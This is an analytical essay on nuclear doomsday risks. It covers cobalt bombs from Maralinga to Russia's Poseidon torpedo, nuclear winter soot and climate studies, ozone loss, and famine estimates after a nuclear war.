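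*Three Ways To End Life On Earth, According To 1962* (Mann, 1962) described Kahn's three technical routes to doomsday for readers of Popular Science: changing the climate, burning everything and killing all living things with radioactivity. Mann pointed out that such bombs could not win a war, because everyone would die. They would be useful only for blackmail, and he compared their owner to a bank robber who threatens to blow up everyone, himself included, with a bottle of nitroglycerin.

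Szilard had made the same point twelve years earlier with his story of the losing side in a long war. This kind of blackmail is weak because its victims can doubt it. A government that threatens to kill its own citizens along with everyone else may not go through with it, and the only sure way to remove the doubt is to give up the power to stop the weapon. An ordinary nuclear arsenal can inflict unbearable losses on an invader without that commitment, and it leaves leaders the option of a smaller response. A state that began building a Doomsday Machine would also give every other state, including its allies, a strong reason to attack before the machine was ready.

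These objections would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, since that person would have no use for a threat and would want to keep the bomb secret. But they would still have to assemble about twenty times the explosive power of all today's usable warheads, along with thousands of tonnes of cobalt, without being caught. Even then, the plan would fail if any group anywhere survived by living carefully for a few decades.

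## Whether anyone has built a cobalt bomb, from Maralinga to Poseidon

No public evidence shows that any country has built a cobalt bomb. Britain put a little cobalt into a small test device in 1957, but only to help measure the explosion. Since 2015 some observers have suspected that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, might carry a cobalt warhead, but it probably doesn't. If it did, the thirty torpedoes Russia reportedly plans could make at most about a seventieth of the cobalt-60 needed to put one gram on every square kilometre of the planet.

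### The cobalt pellets at Maralinga

Britain exploded seven nuclear devices at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert, in 1956 and 1957. The last three, known as Operation Antler, were meant to test components for hydrogen bombs, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Nuclear bomb test at Maralinga*. The first Antler device, Pixie, exploded on a tower at the Tadje site on 14 September 1957, with a yield of about 0.9 kilotons, a sixteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. EBSCO's *Nuclear tests at Maralinga* gives 91 tons, about a tenth of the usual figure and probably an error.

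Pixie contained pellets of ordinary cobalt, and neutrons from the explosion would turn some of it into cobalt-60. Scientists hoped to measure how radioactive the pellets had become and work out how many neutrons had passed through them. From that they could calculate how many nuclei had split, and so the yield. The method worked badly because the cobalt captured far fewer neutrons than predicted, and Britain did not try it again.

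The failure also suggests a problem with Szilard's weapon. Cobalt captures slow neutrons easily, but neutrons leave an exploding bomb at high speed, and cobalt is thousands of times less likely to capture them until collisions slow them down. A purpose-built cobalt bomb, surrounded by a thick layer of cobalt, would capture more neutrons than a few pellets would, but it would still waste many of them.

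Pixie could have made only a little cobalt-60 at Maralinga. A 1-kiloton fission explosion releases about 2 × 10²³ neutrons beyond those that sustain the chain reaction. If cobalt captured all of them, it would form about 20 grams of cobalt-60, and Pixie's pellets must have made much less.

Tiny amounts are dangerous at close range, though. According to *Operations Buffalo and Antler*, an Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs summary of a royal commission's findings, people at the range found some of the pellets by accident after the Antler tests, and special aircraft flew them to Britain in large lead containers. The pellets also started rumours that Britain was developing a cobalt bomb. Any cobalt-60 still at Maralinga has been through thirteen half-lives and has about one nine-thousandth of its original radioactivity. The lasting contamination there is mainly plutonium, which British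 scientists scattered with ordinary explosives in other experiments.

Soviet engineers probably made more cobalt-60 than this without trying to. In March 1971 they set off three 15-kiloton devices underground in the Perm region to dig part of a canal, and neutrons produced cobalt-60 in the steel around the devices. When scientists surveyed the site forty years later, cobalt-60 still gave about half of the gamma dose, although more than 99 per cent of it had decayed. The devices got most of their energy from fusion, so they left little caesium-137. The crater is now a lake surrounded by young forest.

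### Why the United States gave up radiological weapons

American scientists thought about radioactive poisons before they had a bomb. In 1943 Robert Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi discussed a plan to poison food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer advised against attempting it unless they could poison enough food to kill half a million men.

The US Army resumed work on radiological weapons after the war. Between 1949 and 1952 its Chemical Corps held 65 field tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, scattering radioactive tantalum as dust and pellets. A presidential committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments in the 1990s estimated that the tests released about 13,000 curies in total, which is as radioactive as 11 grams of cobalt-60. In 1953 the army dropped its plans for much larger tests, and it soon abandoned the programme.

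Such weapons had practical drawbacks. The radioactive material had to come from reactors, which could otherwise have made plutonium for bombs. It decayed in storage, and anyone who handled it needed heavy shielding. Then in 1954 the Castle Bravo test showed that a hydrogen bomb could contaminate thousands of square kilometres as a side effect.

A cobalt bomb would avoid the storage problem, because its cobalt is harmless until the bomb explodes. It also would not have been especially hard to design. In 1956 the United States tested two versions of one hydrogen bomb at Bikini. One had uranium around its fusion fuel and got 87 per cent of its energy from fission. The other had lead in place of the uranium and got 15 per cent. Designers who could replace uranium with lead could presumably have used cobalt. But cobalt would not have added energy to the explosion, as uranium does when it splits.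 A cobalt version would therefore have been less powerful than the uranium one and left longer-lasting fallout than the lead one, and it is hard to see what American war plans would have gained from it.

No treaty specifically bans cobalt bombs. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on radiological weapons, but negotiators never completed it, and the draft excluded nuclear explosives anyway.

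### Status-6 becomes Poseidon

In November 2015 Russian state television broadcast footage of President Putin meeting his generals that showed a page describing a huge nuclear-powered underwater drone named Status-6. The policy researcher Edward Geist (2016), in *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?*, translates part of the drone's stated purpose as creating "zones of extensive radiological contamination" that nobody could use for military or economic activity for a long time. The Kremlin said the broadcasters had shown secret material by mistake, though many analysts suspected a deliberate leak. The government newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta speculated that the warhead would be a cobalt bomb.

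Putin officially announced the weapon in 2018, and the defence ministry named it Poseidon after a public vote. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes a torpedo 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. It could cross the Atlantic or the Pacific and strike the American coast.

After the leak, reports gave the warhead a yield of tens of megatons, but recent figures are much lower. *2M39 Posejdon*, on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, gives 2 megatons and adds that some sources put it far lower. *Nga thử nghiệm tàu ngầm mang ngư lôi hạt nhân Poseidon*, on the Vietnamese news agency's site VietnamPlus, gives 1 to 2 megatons and notes that there is no official confirmation. At 2 megatons, a Poseidon would have more than four times the yield of the largest American missile warhead but less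 than a seventh of Bravo's.

Portal Obronny also repeats a claim that one such explosion would raise a radioactive tsunami up to 500 metres high. A rough calculation rules this out. The energy of a wave per square metre of sea is

E = ρgH²/8

where ρ is the density of seawater, g is the acceleration due to gravity and H is the height of the wave. For a 500-metre wave this comes to about 310 million joules per square metre. Two megatons is 8.4 × 10¹⁵ joules, so even if all of it went into the water, it would be enough for only about 27 square kilometres of such waves. Waves that high would also break unless their crests were at least 3.5 kilometres apart. The explosion could therefore raise one crest less than 8 kilometres long. In reality only a few per cent of the energy would go into waves at all.

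Putin said that a submarine launched a Poseidon on 28 October 2025 and that the torpedo's reactor then started and ran for a time. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports in *Русия започна изпитанията на "Хабаровск"* that there is no independent confirmation, although some Western observers noticed six unidentified ships near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya that day. Kristensen and Korda say only that Russia "claimed" to have tested the torpedo, and they include no Poseidons in their count of Russia's nuclear forces for January 2026.

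The submarine *Belgorod*, which the Russian navy received in 2022, has carried the weapon during tests. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed for Poseidon from the start, first went to sea on 17 August 2026, Nilsen reports. It can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. The navy was originally due to receive it in 2020, and it still has to pass further trials, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*.

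Putin said in July 2026 that Poseidon would soon be ready for duty. Moscow has made similar promises for years, and Portal Obronny notes that the date has slipped several times. *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026), from the Russian news site Lenta.ru, cites experts who expect the first Poseidons to go on duty by the end of the 2020s.

### Geist's case against a cobalt warhead

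Geist thinks a cobalt bomb would kill fewer people than an ordinary hydrogen bomb. Cobalt fallout starts out so much weaker than ordinary fallout that most people would have time to leave.

Geist argues that cobalt might for this reason be better at making an enemy abandon territory without killing many people at once. The doses involved support his argument. After the Fukushima accident, Japan evacuated districts where people would otherwise have received more than about 0.02 sieverts in a year. One gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre would give someone outdoors 2.9 sieverts in the first year, so about a hundredth of a gram per square kilometre would be enough to require evacuation by the Japanese standard.

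A 2-megaton bomb that got all its energy from fusion and wasted no neutrons could make about 240 kilograms of cobalt-60. If 1 per cent of that reached land and spread evenly, it could put an area the size of the United Kingdom over the limit.

Geist's main objection is that the cobalt would not spread evenly. Nobody could predict well where it would land, least of all after an underwater explosion, when the fallout depends heavily on depth. In the American Baker test of 1946, a bomb of about 20 kilotons exploded less than 30 metres down in Bikini's lagoon and covered the surrounding ships in radioactive spray. The US Navy could not clean most of them. The American Wigwam test of 1955, 600 metres down in the open Pacific, left nearly all its radioactivity in the water. High winds over the American east coast also mostly blow out to sea, and would often carry the fallout away from the cities.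 Geist concluded that Russian leaders would have little confidence that the fallout would reach the intended areas. He thought the drone itself was real, but that the Kremlin was probably not developing a cobalt bomb.

He was right about the drone. He inferred his conclusion about the warhead from what would make military sense, and that inference is weaker if the government that owns the weapon doesn't need precision. The defence analyst William Alberque regards Poseidon as mainly a weapon of retaliation that in practice serves to intimidate the West, according to *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. A government retaliating for the loss of its own cities might not care much which part of the enemy's coast it made uninhabitable.

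The leaked page is the best evidence for a cobalt warhead, because an ordinary 2-megaton warhead would be poorly suited to what it describes. If half the yield came from fission, the explosion would make about 2 kilograms of caesium-137, less than a tenth of the amount released at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had to close a large area after Chernobyl, but much of Poseidon's caesium would probably end up in the sea. Adding cobalt or using a much larger warhead could contaminate wide areas for years. By the same calculation, a 50-megaton warhead would make about 50 kilograms of caesium, so the page may describe an early design with the yield given in the first reports. The page may also have been written to frighten foreign viewers, in which case its wording would be weak evidence about the warhead. None of the public evidence shows that Russia has made or tested a cobalt casing.

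### How many Poseidons it would take

Slovenske novice puts Russia's planned total at 30 Poseidons. The table gives each one a hypothetical 2-megaton cobalt warhead and compares them with the 4,200 megatons that would produce one gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre. In both cases, the assumptions are that all the energy comes from fusion, the cobalt captures every neutron, and the dust spreads evenly over the whole Earth.

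| Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Share of the 4,200 megatons | First-year dose outdoors (sieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Poseidon | 2 | 1/2,100 | 0.0014 |
| Thirty Poseidons | 60 | 1/70 | 0.04 |
| One 100-megaton bomb | 100 | 1/42 | 0.07 |

The dose from one Poseidon would be less than people receive each year from natural radiation. All thirty would give someone who was always outdoors about a third of a sievert over a lifetime, if rain never washed the cobalt away. That would add nearly 2 percentage points to the risk of dying from cancer. Worldwide, this could cause more than a hundred million deaths, but humanity would survive. Real doses would be far lower, because explosions in coastal waters would leave much of the cobalt in the sea.

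Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) was closer to the right scale. Its Soviet ambassador describes a doomsday machine made from fifty bombs in the hundred-megaton range, or about 5,000 megatons in all. To reach even 4,200 megatons with 2-megaton torpedoes, Russia would need 2,100 Poseidons, enough to fill 350 submarines like the *Khabarovsk*. On Szilard's figures, it would need about 20,000 Poseidons.

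## Nuclear winter after 150 million tonnes of smoke

Smoke from burning cities could darken every country on Earth for years, even those not attacked. In the scenario climate scientists have studied most, a war between the United States and Russia sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The world then cools by about 8°C on average and stays cold for most of a decade. Climate models give broadly similar estimates of the cooling, but scientists disagree about whether the fires could put anywhere near that much soot so high.

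This cold, dark period is called nuclear winter. Researchers measure the smoke in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The black carbon in smoke, also called soot, absorbs sunlight strongly. The rest is mostly organic carbon, which absorbs much less. Studies differ in which of the two they count, so their totals are easy to confuse.

### What would burn

The 150 Tg scenario requires roughly the war that Toon, Robock and Turco described in 2008, in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons strike populated areas. *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an essay by the laboratory scientist Steven Starr for the Federation of American Scientists, cites published estimates of up to 180 Tg of soot and smoke from a war on that scale. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 4,000 warheads deployed in January 2026, so both sides would have to fire nearly everything they had ready, and mostly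 at cities. A war aimed at missile silos and airfields would burn much less, and physics cannot predict which targets a few leaders would choose.

For a given set of targets, the soot depends on four quantities. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses a formula from research on forest fires:

soot = A × F × C × e

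Here A is the area burned, F is the fuel per square metre, C is the fraction of the fuel that burns, and e is the fraction of the burned fuel that becomes soot.

Estimates of F vary several-fold. In 1983 Richard Turco and colleagues assumed 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre in city centres and 30 in suburbs. A 1991 inventory of American cities found only 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre overall. Hamburg had about 150 or more when it burned in 1943. Recent studies mostly assume 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant, or 110 kilograms per square metre in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. Researchers have checked this rule district by district only in Washington, where the figure ranged from 3 to 38 tonnes per person, according to the National Academies.

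The amount of fuel also affects what kind of fire develops. In a firestorm, many fires merge under one rising column of hot air, which draws in wind from all sides, and nearly everything burns. The usual conditions are at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, a wind below about 13 kilometres an hour, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is just an estimate for Hiroshima, the firestorm with the least fuel. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded some of the city and there was less to burn. Most climate studies still assume that every warhead starts a firestorm. Doubts about that assumption go back at least to 1979, when the Office of Technology Assessment noted that some experts thought American and Soviet cities held too little fuel, according to Atomic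 Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

Nobody has good measurements of e, the share of the fuel that becomes soot. The SCOPE study of the 1980s had to rely mainly on small laboratory fires. Toon describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as "now non-existent" in the announcement of his 2026 lecture, according to CISAC. The 1983 study estimated that 4,950 Tg of urban fuel would produce 46 Tg of soot, a little under 1 per cent. At that rate, 150 Tg of soot would require the fuel of about 1.5 billion people, at 11 tonnes per person. At 2 per cent, it would require the fuel of about 680 million people.

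The war modelled in 2008 would kill or injure 770 million people, so it could produce 150 million tonnes of soot. That total assumes that nearly all the fuel in the burning areas burns and that about 2 per cent of it becomes soot. If either assumption is too high by a factor of two, the total falls to 75 million tonnes, even before rain removes any soot.

### How the soot would rise and stay up

Soot has a lasting effect on climate only if it rises above the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The troposphere is about 7 kilometres deep at the poles and up to 20 at the equator, and rain and snow usually clear smoke from it within a week or so. The stratosphere above it is dry and its air mixes slowly, so fine particles can stay there for years.

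Hamburg's firestorm sent smoke up to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the boundary with the stratosphere. Larger and hotter fires send smoke higher, and strong winds keep it lower. Moisture also has a large effect. Water vapour in the rising air releases heat as it condenses, which can lift the smoke several more kilometres, but the resulting rain washes some of it out. The National Academies call this removal by rain a major unknown.

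Smoke that stops just below the stratosphere can still rise into it. The smoke's dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke up. Researchers call this self-lofting and have observed it by satellite. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, although soot probably made up only about 2.5 per cent of it. City smoke would contain more soot and should rise faster.

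The same fires give a rough idea of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. From satellite data, the National Academies estimate that the bushfires produced 7.5 Tg of fine particles and that about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere. Dividing these central estimates gives a share of only 15 per cent, but the Academies put it at about a quarter, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. Their figure is higher because they averaged the ratio over a wide range of possible values, and a few very small values for the total smoke raise that average.

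Volcanic particles stay in the stratosphere for one to several years. Soot would probably stay longer because sunlight keeps lifting it. In a 2007 simulation by Alan Robock and colleagues, the soot took four to five years to fall to about a third of its initial amount. That estimate could be too long. The National Academies note that some models treat stratospheric smoke as pure black carbon, which makes it rise very fast and very high. Real smoke would also contain organic carbon, but nobody knows how much.

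### How dark, cold and dry it would get

A simple calculation shows why 150 Tg is enough to matter. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, it comes to

150 × 10¹² g / (510 × 10¹² m²) ≈ 0.29 g/m²

The fraction of overhead sunlight that passes through a layer of soot is about e^(−km), where m is the mass of soot per square metre and k is the area over which one gram absorbs light. For fine soot, k is roughly 5 square metres or a little more. km is then about 1.5, so between a fifth and a quarter of the light gets through.

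In computer simulations, somewhat more light gets through than this, partly because some of the soot falls out early. Starr writes in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists that the northern hemisphere would lose up to 70 per cent of its sunlight and the southern hemisphere up to 35 per cent. The south would stay brighter because nearly all the cities that burn are in the north and the smoke takes time to spread.

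Each further tonne of soot also blocks less light than the one before. By the same formula, 50 Tg would block about 39 per cent of overhead sunlight and 150 Tg about 77 per cent, so tripling the soot only doubles the loss. When Robock and colleagues simulated 50 Tg in 2007, they found about half the cooling they had found for 150 Tg. An error in the amount of soot therefore matters somewhat less than it first appears to, at least near the top of the range.

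Land cools within weeks because soil and rock store little heat. The oceans cool slowly and could stay colder than normal for decades after the sky clears. Less water evaporates from a colder surface, so less rain falls. Robock and colleagues found that global rainfall dropped by about 45 per cent. Forecasts of local rainfall are much less reliable than forecasts of the global average, because they depend on how winds and monsoons shift.

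### What the climate studies found

Turco, Toon and three co-authors, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first detailed study of nuclear winter in 1983. They assumed a war of 5,000 megatons that produced 225 million tonnes of smoke, about 70 million tonnes of which was soot. More than a third of the smoke came from burning forests and grassland. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to bring warmth from the oceans. Simulated temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C.

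Other scientists quickly attacked the result. The physicist Fred Singer argued that the cities would produce too little soot and that rain would remove nearly all of it on the way up. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel criticised the choice of assumptions, according to CamxRisk's blog post *Nuclear Winter* (2024). In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had helped to develop the theory, published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the warmth of the sea. Its cooling was milder and shorter, and they thought it looked more like autumn than winter. Turco and his co-authors reviewed the newer models in 1990 and accepted part of this. They expected midsummer temperatures on land in the northern middle latitudes to fall by an average of 10 to 20°C, and by as much as 35°C in places.

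Robock and colleagues studied nuclear winter again in 2007, using a NASA climate model that included the deep ocean. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) says this was the first nuclear winter study to use such a model and the first to simulate a whole decade. In the simulation, summer temperatures fell by about 20°C in much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China for the first two years. A decade later, they were still about half that far below normal.

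In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated the 150-million-tonne case in a model with a finer grid and a much more detailed upper atmosphere. The soot cleared sooner than in the 2007 simulation, but the cooling in the first few years was at least as severe.

| Study | Model | Smoke or soot assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | One column of air | 225 Tg of smoke, including 70 Tg of soot | Land at −15 to −25°C |
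| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Review of three-dimensional models | Range of estimates for a full war | Northern land 10–20°C colder in midsummer |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | NASA model with a full ocean | 150 Tg of soot | World 7–8°C colder, and still 4°C colder after ten years |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | Finer grid, detailed stratosphere | 150 Tg of soot | World about 8°C colder for several years |

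The cooling of 15–20°C in one early three-dimensional study is for land under the smoke, while the 8°C figure from 2019 is an average over the whole planet, most of which is sea. CamxRisk takes the drop between them as a sign that better models produce a milder winter. But in the farming regions, summers in the modern models are about as cold as those in the 1990 review, and the cold lasts years longer.

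The bigger change is that the modern scenario has more than twice as much soot as the 1983 study, from a war with less than a tenth of the explosive power. This is partly because almost all its weapons target cities, whereas most of the earlier war's megatons fell elsewhere. In the 1983 study, only about 3.5 Tg of urban soot went directly into the stratosphere. The modern studies start with all 150 Tg in or just below the stratosphere, so they skip the most disputed steps.

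### The Los Alamos fire simulation

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to simulate those steps. They used a scenario that Robock and Toon had studied in 2007, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities and 5 million tonnes of soot reach the upper troposphere. Reisner's team simulated one explosion and the fire it started, then multiplied the result by 100.

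Their fires made about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below 5 Tg, but only about 0.2 Tg, or 5 per cent, rose above 12 kilometres, and their climate model produced no nuclear winter. When the team put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere instead, they got roughly the same cooling as Robock and Toon. The two sides therefore agreed about how soot affects the climate but disagreed about how much of it the fires would lift high into the atmosphere.

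Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The team had based its city on a part of Atlanta with much open ground and little fuel, but Indian and Pakistani cities are far more crowded. The simulation covered less than an hour, but the Hiroshima fire burned for at least four. It also left out the heat that condensing water releases. Reisner's team ran further simulations with denser fuel and stood by its conclusion.

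Later modelling partly supports both sides. In 2020 a group led by Benjamin Wagman at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory varied the fuel and the weather. According to the National Academies, weak fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres up and hardly affected the climate, while intense ones put much of it in the upper troposphere and caused noticeable cooling. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that firestorm smoke needs the heat of condensing water to reach the stratosphere. This supports Robock's complaint about the missing heat, but it also means a fire in dry air might have little effect on the climate.

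None of this work simulated a war between Russia and the United States, whose warheads would start much larger fires. The table shows how much the result could vary with the share of soot that reached the stratosphere, if such a war produced 180 Tg of it.

| Basis for the share | Share reaching the stratosphere | Soot there (Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos simulation, 2018 | 5% | 10 |
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 8% | 14 |
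| Australian bushfires | 15–28% | 27–50 |
| The 150 Tg scenario | 83% | 150 |

The two lowest rows for soot probably understate how much gets through, because large fires loft smoke better than small ones and the 1983 figure leaves out self-lofting. The bushfire shares are for ordinary smoke, much of it from fires that never formed a tall column. For an all-out attack on cities, 30 to 100 Tg seems more plausible than either extreme, but that is a guess, and the evidence can't rule out 150 Tg.

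### The National Academies, the UN panel and Toon

In their June 2025 review, the National Academies judged that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well, but know much less about targets, fires, ecosystems and how people would behave. The committee did not estimate how much soot a war would produce or how cold the world would get. It did no modelling of its own and left out fallout.

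The committee warned that errors also accumulate from one step to the next. The largest of its four scenarios uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the war modelled in 2008, because the committee expects states to fire only about half of their arsenals.

The committee wants several research groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the launch, it also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible for planning relief or estimating the likely death toll, but assessing the risk of extinction still requires studies of the extreme cases, because only they could kill everyone.

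Toon welcomes the call for research but complains that no US federal agency has set up a programme, either since the call or in the 40 years before it. His lecture announcement suggests practical steps, such as using satellite measurements of buildings to improve the estimates of fuel. CISAC reports that he thinks environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, bringing the death toll close to the population of the planet. He says these deaths are hard to predict.

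The United Nations has begun its first assessment since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel to carry it out. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted in favour, including China, and Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel has 21 members and held a public consultation in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel's report is due in 2027.

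Masao Tomonaga, a panel member and doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that he wanted science to demonstrate that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Existing studies do not support so strong a claim, and the panel will be more convincing if its report tests the claim instead of assuming it.

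Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists who work on disarmament, held a workshop on the same subject in Stockholm in June 2026. The resulting papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), focus on the Nordic countries and on getting scientific results to policymakers.

### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s scientists worried mainly about nitrogen oxides, which form when a fireball heats the air and destroy ozone if they reach the stratosphere. Today's smaller warheads would carry less of these gases that high. The greater concern now is that soot absorbs heat and warms the air around it, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Even a regional war might warm parts of the stratosphere by as much as 80°C, according to studies cited by the National Academies.

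Bardeen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a regional war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would destroy about 25 per cent of the world's ozone, and a war producing 150 million tonnes about 75 per cent. In 2025 Simchan Yook and colleagues added chlorine and bromine from burning cities to the regional case and found a loss of about 40 per cent. Researchers are still revising the chemistry in these models, so estimates for a large war may rise too.

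After a large war, though, the soot would at first block ultraviolet light along with the rest of the sunlight. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used these simulations to estimate how much ultraviolet light would reach people on the ground. In the 150 Tg case, UV-B, the part of sunlight that causes most sunburn, fell by about 90 per cent within six months. The soot then cleared faster than the ozone recovered, so UV-B rose to about 40 per cent above normal by the eighth or ninth year. The UV index, on which 11 is already extreme, passed 35 in the tropics.

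Xu and colleagues then estimated that the large war would lead to about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years and up to 17,000 fewer over the following decades, because the dark years would prevent more deaths than the bright years caused. They estimated that the regional war would lead to between 21,000 and 75,000 extra deaths over a century. The paper compares these totals with the 72,000 people a year who died of skin cancer around 2000, but even the highest estimate averages only 750 extra deaths a year.

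The result for the large war is not reassuring. The calculation uses the world's population in 2000 and assumes that nobody dies in the war or the famine and nobody changes their habits. In reality, many of the people spared skin cancer would already have starved. Children born after about the seventh year would get the extra ultraviolet light without having lived through the dark years.

Ultraviolet light alone could not end humanity, because clothes, hats and roofs block it. Its effect on food is harder to judge. It would reach crops and plankton just as the cold was easing, and Xu and colleagues say researchers have yet to measure the damage.

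### Comparison with the dinosaurs' asteroid

An asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck Mexico 66 million years ago, and about three-quarters of known species died out. Starr writes that a nuclear winter would cause a similar mass extinction, although he calls it debatable whether humans would die out. Toon and Robock wrote a book about the parallel, *Earth in Flames* (Robock, 2025). The announcement of Toon's lecture describes the asteroid's effects as physically similar to those of a nuclear winter but more extreme.

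Conditions after the asteroid impact were far more extreme. In 2017 Bardeen, Toon and others simulated the climate after the impact with 15,000 million tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in the nuclear scenario. They based this estimate on the soot found in rocks of that age. Other researchers think much less soot reached the stratosphere, perhaps a tenth as much, but even that would be ten times the nuclear figure. The impact also threw up huge amounts of dust and sulphur.

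Sunlight at the ground falls exponentially as the amount of soot rises. With 15,000 Tg, the simple formula gives a fraction of about e⁻¹⁵⁰, so essentially no light would get through. In the 2017 simulation, it was too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year, and the land cooled by as much as 28°C. With 150 Tg, a fifth or more of the light would still reach the ground, and plants could keep growing wherever it stayed warm and wet enough.

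Small mammals, birds, turtles and crocodiles survived the impact, so parts of the world stayed habitable through a winter much worse than any that today's arsenals could plausibly cause. But almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, and most people weigh more than that. Large animals, including humans, need a lot of food and breed slowly. Unlike the dinosaurs, people can store grain, burn fuel, fish from boats and move crops to warmer places, so their chances depend much more on what they do in the first year.

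## Australia, New Zealand and the survivors of a nuclear famine

Hunger would kill far more people in a nuclear winter than cold would. The most detailed study of the famine estimates that 150 million tonnes of soot would cause more than five billion people to starve but leave over a billion with enough to eat. Australia and New Zealand have the best chance of feeding their whole populations, though people would survive in many other places too. Published estimates of the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction by 2100 range from 1 per cent to well below 0.1 per cent.

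### How many people would starve

In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined three computer models to estimate the famine after a nuclear war. A climate model projected the sunlight, temperature and rainfall in each region. A crop model used these projections to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimated the catch at sea. The team assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the same percentage as those of these four.

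They then added up the food each country could produce in the second year after the war, assuming that people ate all stored food in the first, and worked out how many people it could keep alive at 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing. The table shows their results if farmers divert half of their animals' grain to people.

| Soot (Tg) | Warheads and yield | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
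|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

All rows but the last describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and warheads also hit China. After that war, global harvests of the four crops are about 90 per cent below normal in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fall less because the sea cools slowly, but fish supply too little of the world's food to make up for the lost crops.

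In the second year, the world produces about 77 per cent less food than normal. If the rest were shared equally, each person would get roughly 650 kilocalories a day and everyone would starve. The study used the 2010 population of the countries it covered, which was 6.7 billion. In this calculation, about 1.4 billion people survive, but only because the food is shared unequally. The same share of today's population would be 1.7 billion.

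Several assumptions raise the estimated death toll. The team assumed that all international food trade would stop, which would leave about 5 per cent of people short of food even with normal harvests. In the 150 Tg case, sending the remaining food where it would save the most lives could keep around two billion people alive. The team also left out cold-tolerant crops, new farmland and food made without sunlight. Other simplifications make the toll too low. The crop model omits killing frosts and extra ultraviolet light, the team assumed that farmers could still get fuel and fertiliser, and the count comes a year or two before the worst harvests.

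Eating the grain now fed to animals and cutting waste would hardly help in the 150 Tg case, because there would be so little grain to divert. At 47 Tg, Xia and colleagues found that there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. The fires after a full war might well put less than 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, so the number of deaths could depend as much on what governments did as on the weather.

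### The headlines about two surviving countries

In March 2026 Lenta.ru, citing the British newspaper the Mirror, reported that scientists had named the only two countries able to survive a nuclear war. Bored Panda's *Scientists Ran The Numbers On Nuclear War* made much the same claim. Both mixed Xia's results with remarks by Annie Jacobsen, a journalist who has written a book about how a nuclear war might unfold.

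In the study, more than six billion people survive the initial explosions, but both stories put the number at about three billion. That is roughly how many would be left if famine later killed five billion of today's eight billion people. The study's largest war uses 4,400 warheads, although the stories suggest that it modeled the launch of all 12,000 in the world.

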